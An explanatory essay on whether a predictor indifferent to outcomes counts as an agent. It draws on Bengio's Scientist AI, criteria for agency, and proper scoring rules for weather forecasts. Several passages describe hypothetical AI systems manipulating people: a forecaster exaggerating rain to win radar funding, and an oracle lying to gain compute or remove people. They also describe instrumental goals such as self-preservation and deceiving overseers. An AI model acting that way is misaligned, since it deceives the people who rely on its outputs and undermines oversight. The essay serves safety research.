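# Is a Predictor That Does Not Care About Outcomes an Agent?

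## The claim that a predictor is not an agent

In AI research, a predictor is a system that takes a question and returns a probability for each possible answer. A weather model is a familiar example. An agent is, roughly, a system that chooses its outputs for their effects. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that developers could build a very capable AI that is a predictor but not an agent. He calls the design Scientist AI and leads the research on it at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal. Other researchers doubt that predicting and acting can be separated so clearly.

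On April 16, 2026, Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, told Bengio he had first heard that Scientist AI was supposed to be indifferent to states of the world, much as a weather model "doesn't care what the weather is", and that by design it could take no actions. He asked whether that was still the core of the idea or whether the system left more room for agency than people had appreciated. Bengio replied that his way of communicating it "could have been better". In his talks he had concentrated on predictors without hidden goals, which people could use as safe oracles (AI systems that only answer questions), while the world was demanding agents. He added that a predictor can help meet that demand, because someone who can ask it how likely a given action is to achieve a given goal can use the answers to build a policy (a rule for acting).

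Bengio still called the predictor non-agentic in the same answer, and Wiblin's write-up of the episode describes a predictor with "no goals at all". In July 2026 LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* drew the contrast again under the heading "A scientist, not an agent". The point about policies was not new either. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Bengio and the Safe Artificial Intelligence For Humanity team (2025), had warned that bad actors could turn the system into an unguarded agent by asking it what to do and feeding it the observations that followed each action. The paper treated this as misuse for guardrails and laws to prevent, but by April 2026 a guarded version of the same conversion had become the next step in Bengio's research programme.

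### One rain forecast

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example that illustrates most of the terms used here. The predictor receives the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns a probability of 0.05. An outcome is a state of the world outside the system, such as rain on that day or anything people do because they read the forecast.

Suppose a club wants to hold an outdoor skating party that day. It values a dry party at 10, a rained-out party at −20 and no party at 0. Those numbers form a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, higher for more preferred ones. With a 0.05 chance of rain, going ahead has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5, which is better than the 0 from cancelling. The club can adopt a standing rule to hold the party whenever the forecast chance of rain is below one third, the point at which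 the two options have equal value. That rule is a policy, which turns what the club observes into what it does. An umbrella seller using the same forecast would have a different utility function, and the forecast contains neither. *The Scientist AI*, an overview from LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, starts from the decision theorist's standard picture of a rational agent, which acts as though it has beliefs and preferences and chooses actions to further its interests. In that picture, the rain model supplies the beliefs, and someone else, such as the club, supplies the preferences and chooses the action.

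"Policy" also has a looser sense. In the interview, Bengio used the word for a separate system that seeks goals. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, use it as researchers in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) usually do, for a map from each input to an action. In this sense, the rain model also has a policy if printing "0.05" counts as an action.

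The remaining terms concern how the model arrived at that number. Its developers give it weather readings from past days, compare its forecasts with the recorded weather that followed, and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its answers. The information that drives the adjustment is the training signal. A common choice is a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. If the model forecast a 0.05 probability of rain, the penalty is about 0.05 if the day was dry and about 3.0 if it rained. Once the developers stop adjusting the parameters, the model is frozen. If it rains on 1 January 2030, the frozen model receives no penalty and does not change.

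Talking about what such a system "wants" can easily obscure this last point. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a post from September 2026, Bengio notes that rewards adjust a network only during training, and that afterwards the network keeps behaving as if they were still coming. He uses words like "seek" and "try" as shorthand for that behaviour, without making any claim about consciousness. Likewise, saying that a frozen model does not care whether it rains has to be a claim about how people built it or what it outputs.

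### Three things "does not care" can mean

The claim that a predictor does not care about outcomes could mean that its developers gave it no preference between outcomes such as rain and dry weather, that no adjustment in training depended on the effects of its forecasts, or that it would return the same number whatever followed from publishing it. An ordinary rain model is indifferent in all three ways, which is probably why the weather comparison is so persuasive, but a more capable system might not be.

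Suppose developers train a rain forecaster in simulation to minimise its total penalty over a whole year. In each simulated year, a town council reads the forecasts, and an alarming one frightens it into buying a better radar if it has the money. The forecaster's inputs include the state of the council's budget. On the first day, the true chance of rain is 0.05, and reporting 0.60 instead raises that day's expected penalty by about 0.7. But if the radar cuts the expected penalty by just 0.01 on each of the 364 days that follow, the exaggeration reduces the penalty for those days by about 3.6. Training on the yearly total therefore pushes the system toward reporting 0.60 in years when the council can afford the radar and 0.05 in years when it cannot, even though the chance of rain is the same. The system lacks indifference in outputs even though it has indifference by design, since nobody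 gave it a preference about rain or radars.

Bengio told a starker version of the story in the interview. An oracle trained to make good predictions for the rest of time could gain by lying now, if the lie led people to give it more computing power or made the world simpler to predict. In the extreme case, that simpler world would have no people left in it. He blames the training signal, which in both stories depends on the forecast's effects as well as the forecast itself.

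The opposite mismatch is also possible. Fornasiere and colleagues say that a classifier trained in the ordinary way on the logarithmic penalty is not goal-directed, but that one whose designers put double weight on one class does have a preference. Doubling the penalty on rainy days changes the best report for a true probability *p* from *p* to 2*p*/(1 + *p*), so 0.05 becomes about 0.095. This biases the system's reports, but the system does not steer outcomes, because it would report 0.095 whether or not anyone cancelled a party over it.

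LawZero's central requirement for developers, which it calls consequence-invariance, is that training never reward or select a predictor for the effects of its deployed answers. The hope is that indifference in training will lead to indifference in outputs. That step needs an argument, because a system could in principle come to steer outcomes without ever being rewarded for it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) accept this in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They argue that dangerous predictors are rare to begin with and that training is unlikely to produce one without a signal pointing toward them. The result they prove is a bound on a probability. A predictor could also learn to steer by imitation. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* traces some of the goal-directed behaviour of language models to the stage at which they learn to predict human text, since the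 people who wrote the text had goals. The training signal at that stage takes no account of how the model's words affect anyone.

LawZero explains what it means by "cares" only in a footnote to *The Case for Scientist AI*, which applies the word to a system whenever the effects of its answers "in some way influence" what it answers. This is the reading about outputs, and it does not depend on the developers' intentions or any inner feeling. By this definition, the radar-winning forecaster cares and the double-weighted one does not.

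Read literally, though, the footnote is too broad. Suppose the skating club asks how likely it is that more than a hundred people will turn up if the club posts the 0.05 forecast on its door. A good predictor's answer depends on what posting the forecast would do, so the predictor would count as caring about consequences merely because it forecasts them correctly. Bengio and colleagues avoid this with a tighter formulation. They call a predictor honest when its outputs depend on its data, its prior (its starting probabilities) and the kind of model it is, and are "entirely unaffected by a utility function" over the answer's downstream effects. The test is to swap the club's utility function for the umbrella seller's and see whether the answer changes. A predictor that passes can still know a great deal about consequences, but it does not choose its answers for their effects.

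### What depends on the answer

Most of the worry about advanced AI agents comes from an argument about goals. In his September post, Bengio describes staying in operation, learning about the world and gaining control over it as stepping stones toward almost any other goal. A capable system that pursues some goal would therefore tend to pursue these too, even if nobody asked it to, and it may deceive its overseers to achieve them. Researchers call these stepping stones instrumental goals, and the claim that very different goals lead to the same ones is called instrumental convergence. In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that to do serious harm other than by mistake, an AI needs both the capability and the intention. He expects capability to keep growing, so intention is the one to remove. If a predictor has no goals, the argument from instrumental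 convergence does not apply to it.

How much that would matter depends on how good the argument is. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates the claim that power would help a wide range of agents achieve their goals from the claim that those agents would be likely to pursue it, and finds the second much harder to establish. Agents have several goals and will not always sacrifice the others for one of them. For example, controlling the city government would help a skating club hold its party, but the club does not seek that control. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, analyses the idea of instrumental convergence in a formal decision-theoretic framework and concludes that it contains "at least an element of truth". However, the idea may predict little, because without knowing an agent's final goals we cannot always tell which of its options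 brings more power. Tarsney finds it more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which is roughly the case that worries Bengio.

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that goals bring dangers. A system without goals could still be unsafe, and Bengio and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They set aside deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and the safety of agents that people build on top of the predictor.

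That last exclusion leads back to Wiblin's question. Answering it for a particular system requires settling two issues, and one is the criterion of agency. When Bengio's team announced the 2025 paper online, a commenter objected that he could easily train an AI that only classifies chess moves by quality, and that it would become an agent just by having its outputs called "moves" instead of "classifications". Another commenter replied that powerful agents are dangerous because they choose outputs to bring about particular results, and adjust those outputs when people try to prevent the results. An oracle's answers instead meet a standard such as truth, however people plan to use them. Both commenters can be right about the same chess program, because the first was considering what a system can do once someone acts on its outputs, and the second was considering how the system arrives at them.

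The other issue is what counts as the system. A participant in the same discussion suggested that a model alone might not be an agent while "the model + the way it is used" might be. LawZero's design already combines the two. It surrounds the predictor with a guardrail, which is program code that withholds an answer when the predicted risk of harm from releasing it is too high. Bengio told Wiblin that the guardrail is "a kind of agentic thing", with the single goal of avoiding dangerous actions. By the tighter test, the combination is not indifferent to consequences, even though the predictor is meant to be, because the answers that get released depend on which outcomes the designers have marked as harmful.

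Abel and colleagues go further and hold that there is no fact about whether a system is an agent except relative to a boundary and a principle for deciding what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. Whichever view is right, anyone who calls a system an agent, or denies that it is one, should state the criterion and the boundary. With the boundary around the rain model alone, the system returns 0.05 whoever asks, but if the boundary also includes the skating club, with its utilities and its one-third rule, the system acts to get the club its party.

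## A thermostat, a rock and a mouse: the tests for agency

Researchers have proposed many criteria for agency, and even a thermostat is an agent under some but not others. They mostly argue from simple examples like this, where people agree on how the thing works and disagree only about whether to call it an agent. Such examples make it easier to understand each criterion before applying it to a predictor.

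### Treating a thing as if it had beliefs

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. The first relies on physics, as when a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The second relies on design, as when someone trusts an alarm clock to ring at the time it is set for without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. In the third, the intentional stance, the observer assumes that the thing is a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those wants in light of those beliefs.

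Dennett holds that if this method yields many reliable predictions of a thing's behaviour, that thing really does have beliefs and desires, because there is nothing more to having them. People easily meet this test, and so does a chess computer that declines to take your knight because it "knows" it would then lose a rook. The method also works to a small extent on a thermostat, which turns off the boiler once it "believes" the room is warm enough.

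Dennett considers the objection that the intentional stance works on everything, even the lectern in his lecture room. If we suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we can predict that it will stay put, and it does. Dennett replies that the stance gives us no new predictions here, since we already knew the lectern would not move and invented the beliefs to fit. With a person or a chess computer, the stance gives us predictions that we have no other practical way of getting.

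But how useful it is to attribute beliefs to a system depends on who is predicting it. An engineer can predict a thermostat without attributing beliefs to it, and Robert Nozick suggested that Martians with perfect physics might be able to predict us the same way. Dennett replies that these Martians could predict every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors, yet fail to notice that countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. He writes that observers are free to take the intentional stance or not, but that the facts about whether it succeeds are "perfectly objective".

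Dennett accepts the thermostat as a degenerate case. It has so few connections to the world that the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, which means little about it is specific to heat. He imagines adding an eye that can spot shivering occupants, enough knowledge of geography to expect cold in Winnipeg in December, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything except heating a room, and makes it more reasonable to say that it has beliefs about the room.

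Many readers still think it is wrong to count thermostats as agents at all. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, shares most of Dennett's outlook but adds the unity condition, which allows talk of beliefs and wants only when it groups together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. An animal that gets food in many different ways, prompted by many different sights and smells, meets the condition because "It does what it thinks will bring it food" covers all these episodes and no single mechanical rule does. A sea creature that waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical fails because the rule about the chemical already covers every episode, and the thermostat fails for the same reason.

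In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) instead treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence of agency rather than its definition, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. By contrast, *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on AI safety, recommends asking how much sense it makes to treat a system as an agent instead of debating whether it is one.

A predictor could do well on Dennett's test and still be indifferent to outcomes. A very good weather forecaster is easy to predict if we suppose that it believes what the evidence supports and wants to report it accurately. We don't also have to suppose that it prefers dry weather.

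### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice of stance into a calculation. They start with a record of everything a system observed and did, and compare two kinds of explanation for it. A "device" explanation is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An "agent" explanation is a goal, together with the assumption that the system usually does whatever best serves that goal. Each explanation assigns a probability to the record. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

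P(agent | record) = P(record | agent) / [P(record | agent) + P(record | device)].

Simpler explanations start with more weight. In the most general version, a device rule ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. A falling stone therefore counts as a device, because Newton's laws predict its path directly, while "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the path's shape. The thermostat is a borderline case because "if it is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally short.

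The most interesting of their informal examples is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. The network proposes moves by reacting only to the current board, and it plays at a high level even without searching through future positions. A mechanical description of it would be mostly an enormous list of numbers, far longer than "it wants to win at Go". Orseau and colleagues conclude that the network strongly invites the intentional stance.

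One test of the calculation used a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The device explanations could use only the triangle's last move and the kind of cell in front of it. The agent explanations had one of the balloons as a goal and allowed for mistakes. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation was about 940 times as probable as the device explanation. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was far more probable. The device explanation was also more probable when the triangle followed the walls, although an onlooker might say that the triangle wanted to avoid them. The agent explanation was still more probable when the triangle took a clumsy route of 66 steps to the blue balloon, where 36 would have been enough, because that balloon was so hard to reach by accident.

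In another run, the triangle moved at random for 100 steps. The probability that it was a device was 0.92, even though neither explanation fitted well. A verdict of "device" can therefore mean little more than that none of the goals on the list fits. A longer list of goals, or devices that could see further, might have changed some of the results.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise two other objections in *Discovering Agents*. First, if a system makes only a single yes-or-no choice, the description of its behaviour is already so short that citing a goal cannot shorten it. Second, the calculation uses only what the system actually did. If a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, it stops the water as well as any plug. Its behaviour therefore fits the goal of stopping the water, and the calculation may classify the rock as an agent.

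### Systems that return to a target

One way to go beyond the record is to disturb the system and see what happens. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations toward a much smaller set of target configurations, even when disturbed along the way. A ball in a valley is a weak example because it rolls to the bottom from wherever someone puts it, but a low barrier is enough to stop it. If the system also includes a robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom, it can cope with the barrier too. A tree is a stronger example than most machines, since it can grow a new trunk after someone cuts it down.

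Many stable or orderly things fail the test. A nudge to a satellite puts it in a new orbit, and nothing brings it back. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it does not tend to return a water molecule that gets outside. The blocking rock also fails, because it does not go back to the hole if the current shifts it. A program that recognises faces by passing an image once through a neural network is an AI system but not an optimising one.

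Flint offers this as an account of optimisation, which he considers broader than agency because the tree optimises without being a goal-directed agent. The definition also applies to whole systems. A room with a heater and a thermostat returns to the set temperature after someone opens a window, so the three together would count as optimising. Flint thinks it is often a mistake to ask which part is doing the optimising, much as it would be a mistake to ask whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. The question has a fairly good answer in some systems, such as the robot and its ball, because a small change to the robot's memory could send the ball to a different place, while no comparably small change to the valley would.

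This is a problem for anyone who wants to know whether the predictor itself is an agent. A predictor and the people who use it may together form an optimising system, and we can't use the definition to work out how much of the optimisation is due to the predictor. Kenton and colleagues make the same complaint, and they designed their own test to find the decision-maker inside the system.

### The mouse on the ice

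Kenton and colleagues call a system an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to it. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly would stay the same size if someone fitted a wider pipe, so it is not an agent by this test.

In the worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares. It can head left or right, but the floor is icy, and with probability 0.25 it slips and ends up on the side opposite the one it chose. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese either by staying on course when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when the cheese is on the left, so its chance is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it heads left, its chance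 is 0.30. If someone changes the ice or moves the cheese, the new chances can be calculated in the same way.

| Chance of slipping | Chance the cheese is on the right | Cheese if it heads right | Cheese if it heads left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the changes will head left in the two middle cases. When the ice is very slippery and the cheese is probably on the right, it heads left in order to slide right. If it does this, its choice of direction depends on what the choice brings about. The change must be large enough to affect which direction is better. If the chance of slipping rises only from 0.25 to 0.4, heading right still gives the mouse a 0.58 chance of getting the cheese. A perfectly rational mouse would still head right, so the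 experimenter would learn nothing from its failure to react.

To make the test precise, Kenton and colleagues distinguish the events in a single run from the rules behind them. In one run, the mouse picks a direction, ends up in a square and either finds the cheese or does not. The rules are the mouse's way of choosing, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual place of the cheese. A mechanism variable represents one of these rules. An experimenter who shoves the mouse to the left once changes an event but none of the rules, while one who lays slipperier ice and leaves it there for many runs changes a rule and gives the mouse time to get used to it. The test is whether the mouse's own rule for choosing then changes.

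Two more experiments show what the mouse wants. First, the experimenter arranges for the mouse to get the cheese or miss it regardless of where it ends up. If the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese. Then the experimenter restores that link and instead makes the mouse's position independent of the direction it picks. If the mouse stops adjusting to the location of the cheese, it had been adjusting because of what its choice could achieve. An algorithm can use results like these to label the direction as a decision and the cheese as its objective. Kenton and colleagues prove that the labels are correct under five assumptions. One is that agents always choose the best policy available after any change they are made aware of, which is a demanding assumption for a mouse or a neural network.

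Suppose someone rewires a thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still turns the heater on whenever the room is cold, which makes the room colder. It does not adapt to the change, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would probably have built it to switch the other way. The thermostat together with the process that created it therefore adapts, so the combination is an agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this a useful result of their definition, because they think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

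### The frozen player

They reach the same two conclusions about systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process counts as an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment. The trained policy generally does not count, because its parameters no longer change.

AlphaGo's policy network fails the causal test, although Orseau and colleagues found it natural to say that it wants to win. If the organisers of a match reversed the scoring, so that the player with less territory won, the frozen network would keep playing for more territory and lose. In an ordinary game, however, it is still a strong opponent. A system that fails the test may pursue something very effectively as long as the world works the way it did in training, so failing is no evidence that a system is harmless.

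The same point applies to predictors, such as the rain forecaster that learned to frighten a town council into buying a better radar. Suppose its developers freeze it and the radar supplier then goes out of business. The forecaster will keep exaggerating whenever the council has money, even though exaggerating no longer gains it anything, so by the causal test it is not an agent. The council still gets false forecasts, and while the supplier was in business, those forecasts did steer the council's spending.

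A frozen predictor therefore qualifies too easily as "not an agent" in this sense. It is better to apply the test to the training process, as Kenton and colleagues recommend for detecting goal-directed behaviour. Training always adapts to something, if only to how developers score the answers. A predictor's indifference depends on whether training would have produced different answers if those answers had affected the world differently. It would have for the radar forecaster, but not for a model that developers train only on old weather records, since the model's forecasts could not have changed what those records contain.

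This can be hard to see from a diagram of the system. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal for a content recommender that maximises the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of the user's actual clicks. This was meant to remove the incentive to change people's opinions. But the developers might build the model from past clicks, which partly reflect how earlier recommendations changed people's opinions. If people had reacted differently, the model would be different, and so would the recommender's policy. On this reading, the recommender does influence its users in a goal-directed way.

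A frozen policy, whose parameters are fixed, can still respond to information about how its actions work if that information is part of its input. Suppose the mouse had trained on many kinds of floor, each with a sign showing how slippery it was. After all learning stopped, it could still read a new sign and head left in order to slide right. The causal test seems to count this as adaptation, provided that the mouse finds out about the change from the sign. This is probably one reason Kenton and colleagues say only that a trained policy "in general" fails the test. A large model that can read a description of its circumstances is much more like the mouse with the sign than like a thermostat.

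A stricter condition would exclude both. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* requires that a system's rules for transforming its inputs change as a result of its own activity. A thermostat that only adjusts its threshold fails, and a model with fixed rules would presumably fail too. As a safety test, this condition would have the same weakness as the causal one, since failing it would not make the frozen Go player any easier to beat.

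### Criteria with several parts

Some authors think that no single property is enough. Ngo's 2020 account of goal-directed systems lists self-awareness, planning, consequentialism (choosing actions for their results), scale (roughly, how far the system's concerns reach), coherence and flexibility. Kenton and colleagues comment that Ngo means agency in a much stronger sense than their own definition requires, and that each property is open to interpretation. The mouse on the ice would pass their test but do poorly on Ngo's list. The two have different purposes, since a mouse is a good example of goal-directed behaviour but not of a system that people fear will take control.

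LawZero's account of agency has three parts, which Fornasiere and colleagues call pillars. Affordances are the actions available to a system. A scale can only display weights, a chess robot can move pieces, and a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes in the environment to others and to favour behaviour that leads to the preferred ones. A chess engine has it because it prefers winning to losing. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. A system can have more or less of each pillar, and it is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three.

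A thermostat scores low on agency because it has one switch and almost no intelligence. LawZero wants its predictor to score low because it would have limited affordances and a marked lack of goals, despite being highly intelligent. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that removing any one of the three pillars (intelligence, affordances and goals) substantially reduces the risk. A clever system that has goals but no affordances cannot affect the world, and one without goals has no reason to use even vast affordances toward any particular end.

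The argument that a predictor has too few affordances to be an agent is weaker than it looks. A predictor that answers questions has at least one affordance, its answers, and their effect depends on who reads them. A forecast that would have little effect in an empty office can lead to an airport closing if the control tower receives it. People can therefore raise a predictor's score on this pillar without changing anything inside it. The claim that it is not an agent then rests mostly on its lack of goals, which is the hardest of the three pillars to check. An engineer can list what a system is connected to and test how well it reasons, but the dispute over the frozen Go player shows that people can know exactly how a system works and still disagree about whether it has a goal.

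### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Abel and colleagues think such disagreements are unavoidable. They begin with a definition that comes largely from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) and divide it into four properties. An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to its observations in pursuit of that goal. (The 2009 version combines the last two.) They argue that an observer has to make a choice before deciding whether a system has any one of these properties. Together, these choices make up a reference frame.

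The choice of a system's boundary is the easiest to accept. A stick can count as part of the person wielding it or as part of the environment, depending on the activity. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes the observer includes in the model. Kenton and colleagues concede that if the model in their own test leaves out the thing an agent ultimately cares about, the algorithm will label the causes of that thing as the agent's objective.

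Goals are harder to identify. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees perfectly fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees", and a rock fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The same problem arises in formal work on inferring goals from behaviour, where a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour because no action is better than any other. Some further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, has to rule out the silly goals. Adaptation raises a similar difficulty. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change. It was unclear which of these standards applied to the frozen mouse that could read signs.

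Abel and colleagues say that their argument is purely philosophical, and that they have no formal proof or even a rigorous definition of a reference frame. Their case for the main claim still seems good, but it may not make the question of agency empty. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Neither description is privileged, but the speed relative to the track is the one to use when predicting whether the train will stop before the buffers. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, yet they also leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and suggest predictive or explanatory power as a possible principle. Dennett used something like this principle to exclude the lectern.

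Once an observer has fixed a frame, some descriptions are wrong. Kenton and colleagues give an example that involves a predictor. In a common design for reinforcement learning, a "critic" predicts how much reward each possible action will bring, and an "actor" takes the action that the critic rates highest. The two parts together learn to get reward, so the system tries to influence the world. Describing the critic as the only decision-maker and the actor as plain machinery hides this, because the critic's only objective is accuracy. The causal test reveals the mistake, since the actor's rule also responds to changes in what its actions achieve, as measured by the critic's ratings. An accurate description has two decision-makers at this level of detail, or one at a coarser level, with an incentive to influence both the state of the world and the reward.

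There is still much to find out about agency even though it depends on the frame. In practice, the danger is that people can pick a frame that suits them. A developer can truthfully say that almost any AI system is not an agent by drawing the boundary around a frozen model and counting only parameter changes as adaptation.

Ordinary usage does little to prevent this, because the term "agent" still has no standard definition, according to *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate agents. The survey contrasts OpenAI's description, which focuses on what the user gets from systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which focuses on who controls the steps and says that language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Neither description settles whether the mouse is an agent. Lassiter and Bent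 rate systems on interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. They also count purely reactive designs, which follow fixed condition-action rules, among the common agent architectures, although Bennett's condition was meant to exclude such systems. Other papers have taken up the causal definition, including *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which notes that AI researchers generally set looser conditions for agency than people do when they discuss humans.

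The table compares the main tests, using the thermostat as a common example. Where the authors did not discuss a thermostat, the verdict comes from applying their definition.

| Test | Question | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | Does treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires predict its behaviour well? | Barely |
| Unity condition | Do beliefs and wants group together behaviour that no single mechanical rule covers? | No |
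| Agent or device | Does a goal explain the record of its behaviour better than an input-output rule? | Borderline |
| Optimising system | Does the whole system return to a small set of targets after a disturbance? | Yes, together with the heater and the room |
| Causal adaptation | Would it change its policy if its actions affected the world differently? | No alone, yes with its designers |
| Three pillars | How much can it do, how far does it prefer some outcomes, and how intelligent is it? | Very low overall |
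| Four properties | Does it have a boundary, its own actions, a goal and adaptive behaviour? | Depends on the frame |

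## A weather model: forecasts that cannot change the weather

A real weather model is the easiest case to judge because its workings are public and hardly anyone thinks it is an agent, so it is a good check on the tests. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation that supplies forecasts to national weather services, runs a machine-learned model called AIFS ENS. Version 2 went into service on 12 May 2026.

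### From two snapshots to a chance of rain

AIFS ENS starts from two recent snapshots of the atmosphere on a global grid of points about 31 km apart. Each snapshot records the wind, temperature and humidity at a series of heights above every point, along with surface quantities such as air pressure, sea temperature and wave height. The model also receives background information such as the shape of the land, the time of day and the amount of sunlight. It then computes the state of the atmosphere six hours later, including some quantities that are not among its inputs, such as rain, snowfall and cloud. The program feeds the result back in as a new starting point, and 60 of these steps produce a 15-day forecast.

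According to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2*, the model's public documentation, the centre produces 51 such forecasts four times a day. They differ because the program injects random noise into the network. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* explains that engineers also inject noise during training, so that the model learns to turn it into a realistic range of possible weather. A user can get a probability by counting forecasts. If 10 of the 51 have rain in Montreal on Tuesday afternoon, the chance is about 0.2.

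ECMWF trained the model first on a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2022, and then on its own analyses from 2018 to 2024. An analysis is a best estimate of the state of the whole atmosphere at one moment, computed from measurements by the centre's older, physics-based system. ECMWF notes that no observations went into the training directly; the developers compared the model's output only with another program's estimate of the weather.

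The penalty for a mismatch belongs to a family built on the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, used it to train FGN, a similar model from Google DeepMind. For a set of N forecasts x₁, …, x_N and an actual value y, their version is

CRPS = (1/N) Σ |xₙ − y| − (1/(2N(N − 1))) Σ |xₙ − xₘ|,

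where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of forecasts. In words, it is the average miss minus half the average distance between forecasts. Suppose four forecasts give 0, 0, 2 and 6 mm of rain for a place where 2 mm fell. They miss by 2 mm on average and differ from one another by about 3.3 mm, so the penalty is about 0.3. If all four had given 0 mm, the average miss would still be 2 mm, but with no spread to subtract the penalty would be 2. The score favours forecasts that disagree when the weather is uncertain.

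The first version of AIFS ENS used a close variant of this formula, which *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) introduced. Version 2 uses a refinement from *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel, 2025). *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) explains that a score computed separately at each grid point does not measure whether neighbouring values form a plausible pattern. The refined version smooths the map, scores the smooth part and the leftover detail separately, and adds the weighted results. The calculation does not include what anyone does with the forecast.

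### Why honesty gives the lowest penalty

Scores of this kind go back to Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wrote that meteorologists had been arguing for more than half a century about how to verify forecasts, partly because they could not agree on a scale of goodness. Probabilities make this harder, since a single wet day cannot show whether 30% was the right forecast. Brier penalised each forecast by the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, and averaged the penalties over many days.

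Suppose the chance of rain, given everything the forecaster knows, is q, and the forecaster reports r. In the form of the score now usual for yes-or-no events, the expected penalty is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r²
= (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

The report r doesn't affect the term q(1 − q), and the other term is smallest when r = q, so the forecaster does best by reporting the probability it actually assigns to rain. If q is 0.3, the expected penalty is 0.21 for a report of 0.3, 0.25 for a hedge of 0.5, and 0.30 for a flat "no rain". A scoring rule is called proper if the honest report minimizes the expected penalty, and strictly proper if no other report does as well.

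Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper. If the penalty were the gap itself instead of its square, the expected penalty would be q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r = q + r(1 − 2q). For any q below 0.5, this is lowest at r = 0, so a forecaster would do best to report a 0% chance of rain when the chance is 30%. Training on that score would produce a system that exaggerates its certainty, even though nobody intended it.

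The algebra also covers the CRPS, which scores a forecast distribution by adding up the Brier penalties for the chance of at most 1 mm of rain, of at most 2 mm, and so on through every possible amount. An honest report gives the lowest expected penalty at each threshold, so it also gives the lowest expected total. Alet and colleagues can therefore call the score strictly proper for a single quantity, such as the rainfall in one place.

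In the calculation, q stays the same whatever the forecaster reports. This is true of rain, but not of a share price that moves when traders read the forecast.

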